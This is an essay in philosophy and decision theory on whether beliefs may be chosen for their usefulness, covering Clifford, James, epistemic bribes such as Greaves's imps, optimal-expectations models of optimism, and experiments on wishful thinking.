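William Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher, opened "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) with a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have warned him that it may not be seaworthy, but a refit would be expensive. So he reminds himself that the ship has come home from many voyages, that Providence will surely protect families in search of a better life, and that suspecting the builders is ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

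Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. In his view, it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

The direct consequences of the belief are all good for the owner, who gets peace of mind, the fares and the money he would have spent on a refit. Indirectly, however, the passengers drown, his habit of testing claims weakens each time he indulges himself, and the people around him take less care to tell him the truth because they learn that he doesn't check. Clifford called the credulous man "father to the liar and the cheat", and this last consequence is close to exploitability, because a man known to believe whatever comforts him will attract people who can profit from telling him comforting stories.

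The proposer of the utilitarian prior thought that counting indirect consequences would prevent such disasters. But counting the harm to passengers protects them only if the owner uses the credence he had before he began to comfort himself. Suppose a refit costs 500 and losing the ship with everyone aboard is as bad as losing 100,000. If his credence that she will sink is 0.05, the expected loss is 5,000 and he should pay for the refit. If he talks himself down to 0.001 before calculating, the expected loss is 100 and the refit looks like a waste.

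### Options that cannot wait

The American philosopher William James answered Clifford in "The Will to Believe", a lecture published in 1896. James thought that Clifford was too afraid of being wrong. People want to believe truths and to avoid errors, and a person who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts this into numbers. Let a true belief be worth R, a false one −W, and suspended judgement 0. For someone with credence p, believing is better than suspending judgement when pR − (1 − p)W is positive, which means when

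$$p > \frac{W}{R+W}$$

If R is 1 and W is 2, she should believe what she finds more than two-thirds likely. If R is 2 and W is 3, the threshold is 0.6. So two people who both have a credence of 0.65 can reasonably differ over whether to believe. Someone with Clifford's temperament might set W at 19 times R and believe nothing below 0.95.

This kind of usefulness is fairly harmless, because the threshold is the same for every proposition and the evidence alone sets the credences. The entry also describes a variant in which some truths matter more than others. A true belief about fundamental physics might be worth 10 and a false one −20, while a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park is worth 1 and a false one −2. The threshold is two-thirds in both cases because the ratio is the same. But if an outsider could raise the value of one truth alone, say to 98 while a false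 belief stayed at −2, the threshold for that proposition would drop to 0.02. A large enough reward for being right would then lead someone to believe a proposition they think is 97% likely to be false.

James thought people could let their passions decide what to believe only when the evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is what he called a genuine option. A genuine option is live, meaning that both alternatives have some appeal to the person choosing. It is also forced, so that declining to choose has the same effect as choosing one side, and momentous, like a one-time invitation to join a polar expedition.

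These conditions rule out the shipowner's belief, since he could have had his ship inspected. They also exclude many frauds. A seller can make an option forced and momentous by announcing that the last flat in the building will go to someone else at noon, but an inspection could still settle the state of the flat. The conditions give less protection against claims that no evidence could settle. James meant them to cover religious faith, and anyone who invents a religion can meet them if it appeals to the listener.

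James's most persuasive case comes from an earlier essay, "The Sentiment of Rationality". A climber in the Alps has got himself into a position he can escape only by a terrible leap. If he trusts himself he will probably make it, and if he hesitates he will probably fall. James said that the climber will therefore be right whether he believes he will make it or believes he will fall.

Confidence helps the climber, unlike the man who flaps his arms, because flapping works no better for a believer. Suppose the climber's chance of surviving the leap is 0.8 if he is confident and 0.4 if he isn't. He can know that confidence doubles his chance without first concluding that he will survive. Complete certainty would still be a mistake, since even when confident he falls one time in five. It would also be dangerous if he had a better option, such as waiting for a rescue party with a 0.9 chance of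 reaching him, because a man certain of the leap would jump anyway. James removes this danger by making the leap the only way out.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

The climber has a reason to want confidence. Philosophers disagree about whether he also has a reason to believe he will succeed. Evidentialists, who think only evidence can be a reason for belief, say he does not.

Thomas Kelly argues that reasons for belief don't depend on what a person wants. Someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends still has a reason to believe a friend who reveals the ending. If her reasons depended on her goals, her wish not to know would remove this one. Nishi Shah starts from how people deliberate. A woman who asks herself whether to believe that it is raining immediately finds herself asking whether it is raining, and a payment for believing it has no bearing on that question. Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes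 reasons by the question they help to answer. A reward for believing something bears on whether it would be good to have the belief. A person can answer yes to that question and still not have the belief, so Hieronymi calls the reward the wrong kind of reason.

All three can accept that a reward gives someone a reason to act, for example to see a hypnotist or to follow Pascal's advice about holy water and masses. They deny that the reward is a reason to believe.

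Susanna Rinard, a leading defender of practical reasons for belief, thinks people should decide what to believe the same way they decide whether to take a job or move house, by asking what would be best. Pragmatists like her don't see it as much of an objection that a person can't adopt a belief at will. Nobody can become fit at will either, but people get fit for good reasons by taking steps that lead there. Barry Maguire and Jack Woods compare the standards of evidence to the rules of a game. The rules determine which moves are good, but someone may have excellent reasons to make a bad move.

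The pragmatists' case is strongest when the stakes are high and the belief is trivial. If a parent could save her child by coming to believe that the number of stars is even, she obviously should. But an evidentialist can agree that she should swallow a pill that gives her the belief. The two sides would then disagree only about whether the belief is rational, which makes no difference to what the parent does.

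For the same reason, evidentialism does not by itself prevent exploitation. Suppose a dealer offers a collector 100 dollars to take a pill that will make her certain that a copy is a genuine Vermeer. The next day his partner sells her the copy for 1,000 dollars. A pragmatist who counts indirect consequences will refuse the pill if she foresees the sale. An evidentialist who treats the 100 dollars as a good reason to take the pill, and who doesn't foresee the sale, loses 900 dollars, just as a careless pragmatist would. Both need to foresee what the dealer will do with the belief, and he has an incentive to hide it. A collector who refuses to alter her beliefs for a reward is safe without foreseeing anything, but she also has to refuse the parent's pill and any pill that would give the climber confidence.

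### A bribe paid in truths

The problem remains even if true belief is the only benefit that counts. Philosophers usually trace this objection to Roderick Firth. In the familiar version of his case, an atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious foundation that funds only believers and can detect pretence. If she can bring herself to believe in God, she will hold one belief that her evidence counts against, but the research will give her hundreds of true ones.

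*Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) defines epistemic consequentialism as the view that someone who knows that a change in her overall beliefs will make them more accurate should make that change if she can. On this view, the scientist should convert. Money and comfort no longer count as rewards, but anyone who can supply truths can still bribe her. The bribe works through the new belief's indirect consequences, since its only direct effect is to add an error.

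Selim Berker thinks that trades like this are always illegitimate. Many moral philosophers object to sacrificing one person for a larger total of happiness, because people are separate from one another. Berker similarly claims that whether a belief in one proposition is justified has nothing to do with whether it leads to true beliefs in others. He also objects when only one proposition is involved. Suppose that 80% of people with some illness do not recover, but that a patient will recover if she believes she will. Her belief would be true, but Berker still finds it implausible that she is required to hold it. The difficulty, as with James's climber, is that her evidence supports the belief only once she holds it and knows what it does.

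Joyce and Weatherson reply that the ban on trade-offs forbids too much. They imagine a forecaster, Bojan, who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. A colleague, Ankita, points out that one of these will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for an average squared error of 0.26. If he moved both to 0.5, the average would be 0.25 whether or not it rains. This is good advice, but following it makes his credence in the false statement slightly less accurate, so Berker's principle seems to let Bojan refuse it. Berker's defenders could answer that rain and no rain belong to one question, which Bojan has misjudged. That seems a fair answer in Bojan's case, but it needs an account of which propositions belong to the same question.

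### Emily and the imps

Hilary Greaves's 2013 paper "Epistemic Decision Theory" makes the problem precise with an example. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten will come out in a minute with probability 1 − y/2. That probability is one half if she is certain the child is there, but if she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

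Squared error measures Emily's inaccuracy as the square of the distance between her credence and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If she is honest, her credence in the child on the grass is 1 and her loss on that child is 0. Her best credence for each of the other ten is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the truth whether or not the child comes out, so she loses 0.25 on each and her total loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead has credence 0 in the child in front of her, she loses 1 on that child, but she can then be certain, correctly, that the other ten will come out, so her total loss is 1.

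Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out the expected loss for every credence in between, assuming that Emily's credence in each of the other children matches its chance of coming out:

$$(1-y)^2 + 10\times\frac{y}{2}\left(1-\frac{y}{2}\right) = 1 + 3y - \frac{3y^2}{2}$$

| Credence in the child on the grass | Chance that each other child comes out | Loss on the child on the grass | Expected loss on the other ten | Total |
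|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.475 | 1.285 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily's best option depends on how many children are in the summerhouse. With three, full honesty is best, giving a total expected inaccuracy of 0.75. With four, every credence gives a total of exactly 1. With five or more, denial is best and full honesty is worst, so someone who controls five such children can get Emily to deny what is in front of her eyes.

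If accuracy is measured logarithmically instead, Emily no longer gains by giving credence 0 to the child on the grass. Her loss on each question is minus the natural logarithm of the credence she gave to the true answer, so a credence of 0 in a truth has an infinite loss. But she can still gain by giving the child a credence close to 0. If she is honest, her total loss is ten times the logarithm of 2, or about 6.9. If she lowers her credence in the child to 0.06, her expected total loss falls to about 4.2. Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure of accuracy, someone can design a case in which believing against the evidence gives the best score.

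Greaves took the case to show a conflict between epistemic consequentialism and the ordinary idea of rational belief, since none of the decision theories she examined could explain why Emily should keep believing the child is there. Emily's evidence is as good as evidence gets, and if an offer from ten mind-reading children can outweigh it, so can a similar offer from anyone else. Some people are still not much troubled by letting her take the deal.

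### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson object that Emily's score leaves out most of what she believes. They argue that it should cover every proposition she can build out of the original eleven. For example, an honest Emily has a credence of 0.5 that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If she takes the bribe, she is certain that this is false, although it is true. The bribe makes her more accurate about other propositions. Her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out rises from 0.25 to 1, and they do come out.

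There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside, and each proposition is true in some of them and false in the rest. All eleven children are outside, but the bribed Emily is certain that the ten are out and the grass is empty. She is completely wrong about the half of all propositions whose truth value differs between the true description and hers, and right about the rest, so her average squared error is 0.5. Joyce and Weatherson prove that no coherent set of credences can do worse. For the honest Emily, their formulas give an average of about 0.2498. By this measure she should refuse the bribe, and they show that the same is true on a wide range of other measures.

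There is a good case for this way of counting even without imps, because a score that covers only a few chosen propositions can reward the worse forecaster. Suppose Ankita is sure that one storm will come during the week, with a 75% chance of Wednesday and a 25% chance of Thursday, while Bojan is sure that no storm will come on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan loses 1 and Ankita loses 0.5625 on each of the two days, or 1.125 in total. Bojan gets the better score, even though only Ankita was right that a storm would come.

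The result has a limit, which Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge. It applies when the bribe requires someone to become certain of a complete and false description of the situation. A smaller lie may still pay, and this is true even in Emily's garden. If she treats the ten children as independent of one another and of the child on the grass, her expected average error over all the propositions is

$$\frac{1 + (1-4y+2y^2)\,Q}{4}, \qquad Q = \left[\left(1-\frac{y}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y}{2}\right)^2\right]^{10}$$

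This gives 0.2498 at y = 1 and 0.5 at y = 0, as before. At y = 0.4 it gives 0.2485, slightly better than honesty. The imps can make the gain as large as they like by changing their terms. If all ten promise to come out as soon as her credence falls to 0.9, she can get almost everything else right by doubting her eyes just a little, and her average error at that credence is only 0.005.

Joyce and Weatherson give a similar example. Someone knows that one event has a 0.9 chance of happening and another has a 0.5 chance. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second becomes certain, and her expected squared error on the two falls from 0.34 to about 0.09. They leave open what a consequentialist should say about this. Counting everything prevents the most flagrant bribes, but it can still reward a small distortion like this one.

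### The belief and the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein think the puzzle conflates Emily's state of belief with the act of getting into it, which she can evaluate separately. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he puts margarine in the basket, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record, and she should correct the record rather than swap the goods. Actions are good when they change the world in the way someone wants, while beliefs are good when they match the world.

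Emily should then judge a set of credences by how well it fits the world as it is now, not by how adopting it would change the world. If she has taken the bribe, she knows that certainty about all eleven children would be more accurate than her current credences. Adopting it would send some of the ten back to their dice, but that doesn't affect how well it fits the world now. So her present state is irrational, even though getting into it was the best act available if accuracy was all she cared about.

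Two more of Greaves's cases show how much these judgements can differ. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. This is a version of the climber's case with simpler numbers. The expected squared error of adopting a credence y is y(1 − y), so the best acts are to become certain of success or certain of failure. An accuracy measure scores these two equally, although certainty of failure kills him. As states, all of Bob's possible credences are acceptable, since each matches the chance it creates. Alice's insecure boss prefers modest people, and her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. Only a credence of 0.5 matches its own chance. But if she wants the promotion, her most useful belief is certainty that she won't get it, which is sure to be false.

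The distinction explains why people feel torn about Emily, but it doesn't stop her from being exploited. Konek and Levinstein agree that an Emily who cares only about accuracy should prefer the act of taking the bribe. The briber then gets what he wanted, even though she knows that her new state is irrational. This verdict depends on a principle that makes her defer to the known chances over her own distorted credences. They concede that the principle would fail if a bribe got her to hold false beliefs about the chances themselves, which a clever briber would presumably ask for.

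Joyce and Weatherson defend a related position. They hold that the aim is to have accurate credences now, and they do not defend causing oneself to have accurate credences later, which they consider a different project. Firth's scientist is therefore not a counterexample to their position, because the scientist's true beliefs come only after the grant.

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, doubts that one can ignore the effects of a belief and still claim to be aiming at the truth. Her example is a yoga student whose perfectly reliable teacher tells her that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. If the student starts at 0.5 and only wants accuracy, she must move to 0 or 1, since only those credences are certain to be accurate. Carr finds this absurd. What the teacher said is symmetrical between success and failure, and it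 would be strange if it supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. The student may also have good evidence, from watching herself, that she tends to stay uncertain.

The usual formula for expected accuracy does allow her to stay at 0.5. It takes her present credence as fixed and asks how each alternative would score against it:

$$0.5\times(1-q)^2 + 0.5\times q^2$$

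This is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.5 at q = 1. A measure that always scores a person's own credence best in this way is called a proper scoring rule. But the student knows that her error would be 0 if she adopted a credence of 1, so she shouldn't expect an error of 0.5 from adopting it. The formula gives certainty a bad score because it counts possibilities in which she fails the handstand, though she would not fail if she were certain. Carr concludes that the formula evaluates credences as mathematical objects, whether or not anyone has them. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also argue that researchers have conflated two projects, and that propriety has no place as a requirement in epistemic decision theory as they understand it.

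Separating acts from states is harder here than in Emily's garden. A student who becomes certain of success ends up in a coherent and accurate state, and the only thing wrong is that she reached it by a change her evidence didn't support. Carr argues that one can't recommend that change as the best act and also condemn it as a bad way to revise beliefs.

Michael Caie accepts that accuracy comes first and takes the idea further. Carr illustrates his position with a student who will manage the handstand if and only if her credence in success is no higher than 0.5. Her most accurate option is to give success a credence of 0.5 and failure a credence of 0. She will then succeed, so her total squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5. But with these credences she will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if she succeeds, and will give away one that pays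 a dollar if she fails. Aiming at accuracy in this way has made her exploitable, because she has taken in 50 cents and must pay out a dollar whatever happens.

Carr would rather keep coherence and the ordinary rule for learning from evidence, and give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. She admits that those rules then need some other justification, and that nobody has supplied one. But her choice has a clear advantage in resisting bribes, because every bribe works by changing what will happen if someone adopts a belief, and those rules don't take such changes into account. If Emily follows them, she will go on believing that there is a child on the grass, even though she knows she could have cut her error from 2.5 to 1.

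## Optimism chosen for the pleasure of hoping

Someone who has booked a holiday enjoys looking forward to it for weeks, and enjoys this more if she expects good weather. Economists call this pleasure anticipatory utility. It is part of the value of holding a belief, because she gets it whether or not the weather turns out to be good. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people whose beliefs best balance this pleasure against the bad decisions that false hope causes.

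Economists usually assume that people's credences match the true probabilities, reasoning that accurate beliefs lead to the best decisions and so make people as well off as possible. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that accurate beliefs do this only if people get no pleasure from looking forward to things. They think it inconsistent to assume that a person plans for the future but enjoys only the present.

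Their model works in two steps. It first gives a person the beliefs that maximize her average well-being over her whole life. She then takes these beliefs for granted, updates them by conditionalization, and does whatever looks best in the light of them. In the simplest case she makes a decision in the first period and gets the result in the second. Her well-being is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{E}[u(c)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E[u(c)]$$

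Here c is what she ends up with and u(c) is its utility. The first average uses her own credences and measures how much she enjoys looking forward. The second uses the true probabilities and measures how well things turn out on average. Her beliefs affect both averages, because they guide her decisions and c depends on what she decides. She can't dream of being rich tomorrow while saving as if she will be poor, just as Clifford's shipowner couldn't enjoy his confidence in the ship and also pay for the refit.

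The second term protects the believer in a way the utilitarian prior does not. Suppose the man on the cliff has a one in a billion chance of being able to fly, with a gain of 1,000 if he can and a loss of 9,000 if he can't. Certainty that he can fly would give him 1,000 in anticipation and then about −9,000 in fact, an average of −4,000, so in the model he doesn't jump. If the true chance were zero, he couldn't hope at all, because Brunnermeier and Parker allow no credence in impossible events, just as a person without a lottery ticket couldn't believe that she would win.

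However, nobody could deliberately follow this rule, because the calculation requires the true probabilities, which the person doesn't know. Brunnermeier and Parker regard the process as subconscious, and their agents are unaware that their beliefs may be biased. In slides from a 2006 talk, they also mention parents and upbringing as an influence on people's priors. Their account avoids the circularity of the utilitarian prior only because something other than the believer's own credences supplies the probabilities.

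### Why a little optimism is cheap

A farmer can plant any area, a, of a risky crop. She earns a if the season is good, loses a if it is bad, and spends a²/2 on the work either way. The true chance of a good season is 0.6, so the true mean payoff per unit planted, m, is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she believes the mean is μ, she maximizes μa − a²/2 by planting a = μ. She then looks forward to a utility of μ²/2, while her true expected utility is mμ − μ²/2.

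With accurate beliefs, she plants 0.2 and expects a utility of 0.02, which is also what she gets on average. If she overestimates the mean by a small amount d, her anticipated utility rises by 0.2d + d²/2 and her true expected utility falls by d²/2. When d is 0.01, the gain from hoping is 0.00205 and the loss is 0.00005, so the gain is 41 times the loss. When d is 0.1, the gain is only five times the loss.

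Brunnermeier and Parker describe the gain from optimism as first-order and the loss as second-order. Near the best decision, a small mistake makes almost no difference, just as a step to one side at the top of a rounded hill barely changes a walker's height. But a small rise in the credence of a good outcome immediately makes the future look better. In this example, some optimism is therefore always better than none, as long as hope has any value.

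How much optimism pays depends on the weight that hope receives. If anticipation has weight w and the result has weight 1 − w, the best believed mean is

$$\mu = \frac{(1-w)\,m}{1-2w}$$

and the farmer's credence in a good season is (1 + μ)/2. The formula applies until μ reaches 1, at a weight of 4/9 in this example. From there on she is certain of a good season.

| Weight on hope | Credence in a good season | Area planted | Anticipated utility | True expected utility |
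|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.225 | 0.0253 | 0.0197 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.0450 | 0.0150 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.1800 | −0.0600 |
| 4/9 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.5000 | −0.3000 |

Once the weight on hope passes one third, she would do better on average to plant nothing.

Shortening the horizon has the same effect as putting more weight on hope. Suppose the farmer spends one month hoping and nine months living with the result, and that each month matters equally. If her well-being is measured over all ten months, hope has a weight of 0.1 and her credence in a good season is 0.61. If it is measured over only the first four months, the weight is 0.25 and her credence is 0.65. If it is measured over the first two, the weight is 0.5 and she is certain of a good season.

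But a longer horizon helps only if it adds time after the result. If the harvest is nine months away and she has one month to live with the result, hope has a weight of 0.9 even when she counts everything, and she is again certain. Pascal's heaven is an extreme case, since a believer can look forward to it all her life without a result arriving while she is alive. Someone who sells hope can also exploit this by delaying when the buyer finds out.

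### Investors who bet against their twins

Brunnermeier and Parker's investor divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one, and is too optimistic about whatever she has chosen to hold. If the risky asset has a higher expected return than the safe one, she either buys more of it than an investor with accurate beliefs would or bets against it. Unlike the farmer at equal weights, she doesn't become certain, because certainty would lead her to stake so much that a bad outcome would leave her with nothing, which the model makes intolerable.

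She also likes long shots. Consider an asset that loses 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. It might, for example, lose about 3% in 99 cases out of 100 and gain about 198% in the remaining one. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that if the prize is rare and large enough, their investor will buy such an asset despite the average loss. Betting against it would give her little to look forward to. The proof doesn't cover investors with bounded utility, because it requires the pleasure of imagining the prize to grow without limit as the prize does.

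Their most striking example is a market in which everyone has the same wealth, tastes and information. The true chance that a share does well is 0.75. With accurate beliefs nobody would trade, but with optimal beliefs the market splits:

- 78% of investors have a credence of 0.82 that the share will do well, and put 19% of their wealth into it.
- 22% have a credence of 0.38 and bet 67% of their wealth against it.

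Nobody has a credence of 0.75. The two beliefs give the same well-being, so their usefulness is no reason to prefer either one. Two people with identical evidence can therefore follow the rule perfectly and end up on opposite sides of a bet. This may help to explain why people gamble against one another, but it is a serious defect in a rule for finding out what is true.

### Savers who are always unlucky

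In another application, a person earns an uncertain income each year and decides how much to spend. She overestimates her future income, so she spends too much when she is young. Each year she expects to keep spending the same amount, but on average she earns less than she expected and has to cut back. She never learns that her beliefs were wrong, because she sees only one income at each age and concludes that she has been unlucky.

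Someone with accurate beliefs in the optimist's position would accept an offer to swap all her future income for its true average value. The optimist may refuse this insurance because the offer looks too low to her. When her income is very risky, though, false hope becomes so harmful that the optimal beliefs change and she buys the insurance. She is then less happy at the start of her life than if nobody had offered it, although her well-being over her whole life is at least as high.

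Brunnermeier and Parker also find that this saver's optimism fades as her life gets longer. At any given age, her spending and her estimate of her future income approach the accurate values as the number of years ahead of her grows without limit. The reason is that she can hope for a comfortable future only by spending as if she will have one. This year's spending sets the standard of living that she looks forward to for the rest of her life, while next year's spending sets it for one year fewer. If she has n years left after this one, discounts by a factor β a year and takes no pleasure in memories, the best beliefs make her treat next year's spending as if it mattered only

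$$\frac{1-\beta^{n}}{1-\beta^{n+1}}$$

times as much as an accurate saver would. At β = 0.95 this is 0.51 with one year left, 0.93 with ten and 0.996 with fifty. A long-lived saver therefore overspends only slightly for most of her life and cuts back sharply near the end.

The calculation assumes that incomes in different years are independent, that the interest rate exactly offsets her impatience, and that her utility is a quadratic function of spending. This last assumption makes her spending depend on her average expected income, not on how uncertain she is about it. False certainty about her income therefore doesn't harm her decisions, while uncertainty would make the future less pleasant to think about. So the optimal beliefs make her certain of her future income however long she lives, although her overestimate of it fades with a longer horizon.

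A long horizon does not remove every kind of optimism. Suppose the farmer plants every year for ever with one fixed credence, discounts at 0.95 a year, and forgets each harvest once it is over. Each year she has one real harvest and looks forward to future harvests with a total discounted weight of 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which is 19. Hope then has a weight of 19/20, so she is certain of a good season every year and loses an average of 0.3 a year. Lasting memories of the bad harvests would reduce this bias. The saver escapes it because overspending today leaves her less to look forward to later, whereas the farmer's losses never limit what she can hope for next year.

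*A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* (Kasa 2012) shows that optimism can also last under a different restraint. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents get their beliefs once, at the start of life, whereas Kasa's choose theirs afresh as time passes and incur a penalty that depends on how far their credences are from the true probabilities. In Kasa's simplest case, someone wants to raise a quantity to a target through effort and luck, and luck contributes nothing on average. If the target is 10, the best effort is 5. An unrestrained optimist expects luck to contribute all 10 and makes no effort. With a penalty of 4 on Kasa's scale, she expects 2 from luck and makes an effort of 4. Her true expected utility is then 1 lower than with the best effort, compared with 25 lower if she makes no effort.

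If the penalty for later optimism shrinks at the same rate as the value of later utility, her optimism never fades. Kasa objects that beliefs chosen once for a whole life may stop being the best ones as events unfold. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that this doesn't happen to their saver, but the proof depends on her extreme overconfidence. Kasa also has the agent fear that her model of the world is wrong, which makes her credences more pessimistic. If the fear exactly offsets the hope, she acts as if her beliefs were accurate. Kasa admits that this result needs an exact balance, and nothing in the model makes one likely.

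### Do people stop hoping when it costs them?

Brunnermeier and Parker argue that their agents are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because their optimism shrinks when mistakes would do more harm. They conjecture that, for the same reason, someone who faces the same problem repeatedly will judge the odds better. Experiments can test whether higher stakes make real people more accurate, but how much a betting opponent could win from such an optimist is a separate question.

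Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 participants. In each trial, participants saw a pattern and said which of two types it was. One type carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock, or of losing money in the later experiments, within eight seconds of the answer. The answer did not affect this risk, but a correct one could earn a bonus, so the best strategy was to report what they saw.

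The researchers varied which type of pattern was threatening, so a participant who found one type easier to recognize wouldn't distort the results. They then subtracted each participant's accuracy on threatening patterns from their accuracy on harmless ones. Someone who identified 80% of the harmless patterns and 70% of the threatening ones would score 10 points of wishful thinking, and someone who always answered "harmless" would score 100.

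In all of the first four experiments, with 1,114 participants, people were significantly less accurate when the pattern was threatening. The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. So people seem to bias their beliefs towards what is comforting, as Brunnermeier and Parker supposed.

People's response to stakes fits the model less well. The researchers varied the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, larger bonuses made people take longer and report concentrating harder, but did not reduce their wishful thinking. Larger possible losses made them more anxious but had no statistically significant effect on the bias. In the fourth experiment, participants could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and larger bonuses did reduce wishful thinking, specifically among people who put in more effort and became more accurate.

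This protection is weaker than the one in the model. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people restrain their optimism by thinking harder when a mistake would have serious consequences, and the fourth experiment is consistent with that. But thinking harder seems to have worked by producing better evidence, so it wouldn't help much with a claim that nobody can check, even if a lot depended on it.

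Earlier experiments gave mixed results:

- **Price forecasts.** Mayraz (2011) showed people charts of past prices and asked them to predict a later one. Chen (2013), in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*, reports that people who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices, and that paying more for accuracy did not change the bias. When Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to replicate the effect, they found pessimism.
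- **Three tasks.** Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and higher rewards for accuracy did not reduce it.
- **Football.** Simmons and Massey (2012) offered fans up to 50 dollars for accuracy, and the fans were still too optimistic about their team.
- **Memory.** Zimmermann (2020) did find that incentives can reduce self-serving errors in what people remember.

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that the laboratory evidence was weak because most laboratory studies had used possible gains, while field studies usually concern things that people dread. Their fifth experiment, with 600 participants, presented the money at stake as either a loss or a gain. Participants showed wishful thinking when they faced a loss but were pessimistic when they faced a gain. Relief from anxiety may therefore be a stronger motive than the pleasure of looking forward to something good,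 and Brunnermeier and Parker's formula does not distinguish between them.

Chen tries to account for pessimism by adding disappointment to the model. People compare the result with what they expected, and a shortfall hurts more than an equal surprise gain pleases. Suppose someone has a 0.5 chance of a prize worth 100 and raises her expectation from 50 to 60. She gains 10 in anticipation. If she wins, her pleasant surprise is smaller by 10. If she loses, the shortfall is larger by 10, which counts as 20 if shortfalls hurt twice as much. On average she loses 15, more than the 10 she gained, so she would rather expect less.

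If she discounts the later feelings by half, however, they count for only 7.5 against optimism, which is again the better choice. Discounting weakened the appeal of Pascal's heaven, but here it encourages false hope, because the pleasure comes before the disappointment. A 1996 study by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez fits this pattern. Students predicted their exam marks a month before the exam and again several times while they waited for the results, and their forecasts changed from optimistic to pessimistic as the results drew near.

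### Offers that change a choice without being accepted

In *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics* (2008), the economist Ran Spiegler raised two objections to the model. According to Chen, the first is that an option the agent doesn't take can change which of the others she prefers.

Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 10 on heads and loses 28 on tails, and a person's well-being is the average of the payoff she expects and the payoff she gets. The bet's true expected value is −9, but if she is certain of heads, she expects to win 10, so her average well-being is 0.5. Not betting would give her 0, so the optimal belief is certainty of heads, and she takes the bet.

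Now a bookmaker also offers a wild bet that wins 20 on heads and loses 100 on tails. If she is certain of heads, she will prefer the wild bet, which has a true expected value of −40, and her well-being will average −10. To keep preferring the modest bet, she must lower her credence in heads to about 0.88. At that credence she looks forward to only about 5.4, which is too little to make up for a true expected value of −9. Her best remaining choice is to give up hope and not bet, so she rejects the modest bet because of an offer she doesn't accept.

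So the bookmaker can get her to take the modest bet by withdrawing the wild one. He hasn't changed the coin or the terms of the modest bet, or given her any evidence about either. Brunnermeier and Parker mention a similar context effect and count it among the observed behaviours that the theory can match. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to describe people, who may well choose like this. It doesn't help anyone who wants to use the rule, because whoever draws up their list of options can influence what they believe.

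Spiegler's second objection is that the model can't explain why people avoid information. Many people at risk of a serious disease put off being tested, apparently because they prefer to go on hoping. *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) had already examined whether models in which people care about their own beliefs can explain such choices. Chen quotes its example of a patient who wants to know everything when she is fairly sure she is healthy, but would rather not know when she is less sure. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent would never turn the test down, because she thinks her credences are accurate and that free information can therefore only improve her decisions.

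Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that their agents can be better off without some piece of information, because it would limit how optimistic they could be, but wouldn't choose to go without it. This is a weakness in the theory as psychology, since some patients do avoid tests. It would be an advantage in a rule for setting beliefs, because an agent who always accepts free evidence has some chance of correcting her mistakes. But whoever sets her beliefs for the sake of her well-being may have a reason to keep the test result from her.

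## What ignoring evidence costs a bettor

Before every home game, a baseball fan has a credence of 0.8 that his team will win, because he enjoys looking forward to a victory. The team's record supports only 0.6. He thinks a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins is worth $0.80, so he buys one whenever the price is lower. How much his optimism costs him depends on who sets the price.

### Random prices and chosen prices

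Suppose that a machine sets the price at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Below 0.60 the fan buys, and so would someone who accepted the record. Above 0.80 neither of them buys. They differ only between 0.60 and 0.80, where the fan pays more than the ticket is worth. At a price of q he loses q − 0.6 on average, so each offer costs him

$$\int_{0.6}^{0.8}(q-0.6)\,dq = \frac{0.2^2}{2} = 0.02$$

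compared with the accurate bettor. One price in five falls in that range, and the average overpayment there is 0.10. The fan still makes money, because many of the tickets are cheap. He gains an average of 0.16 per offer, while the accurate bettor gains 0.18.

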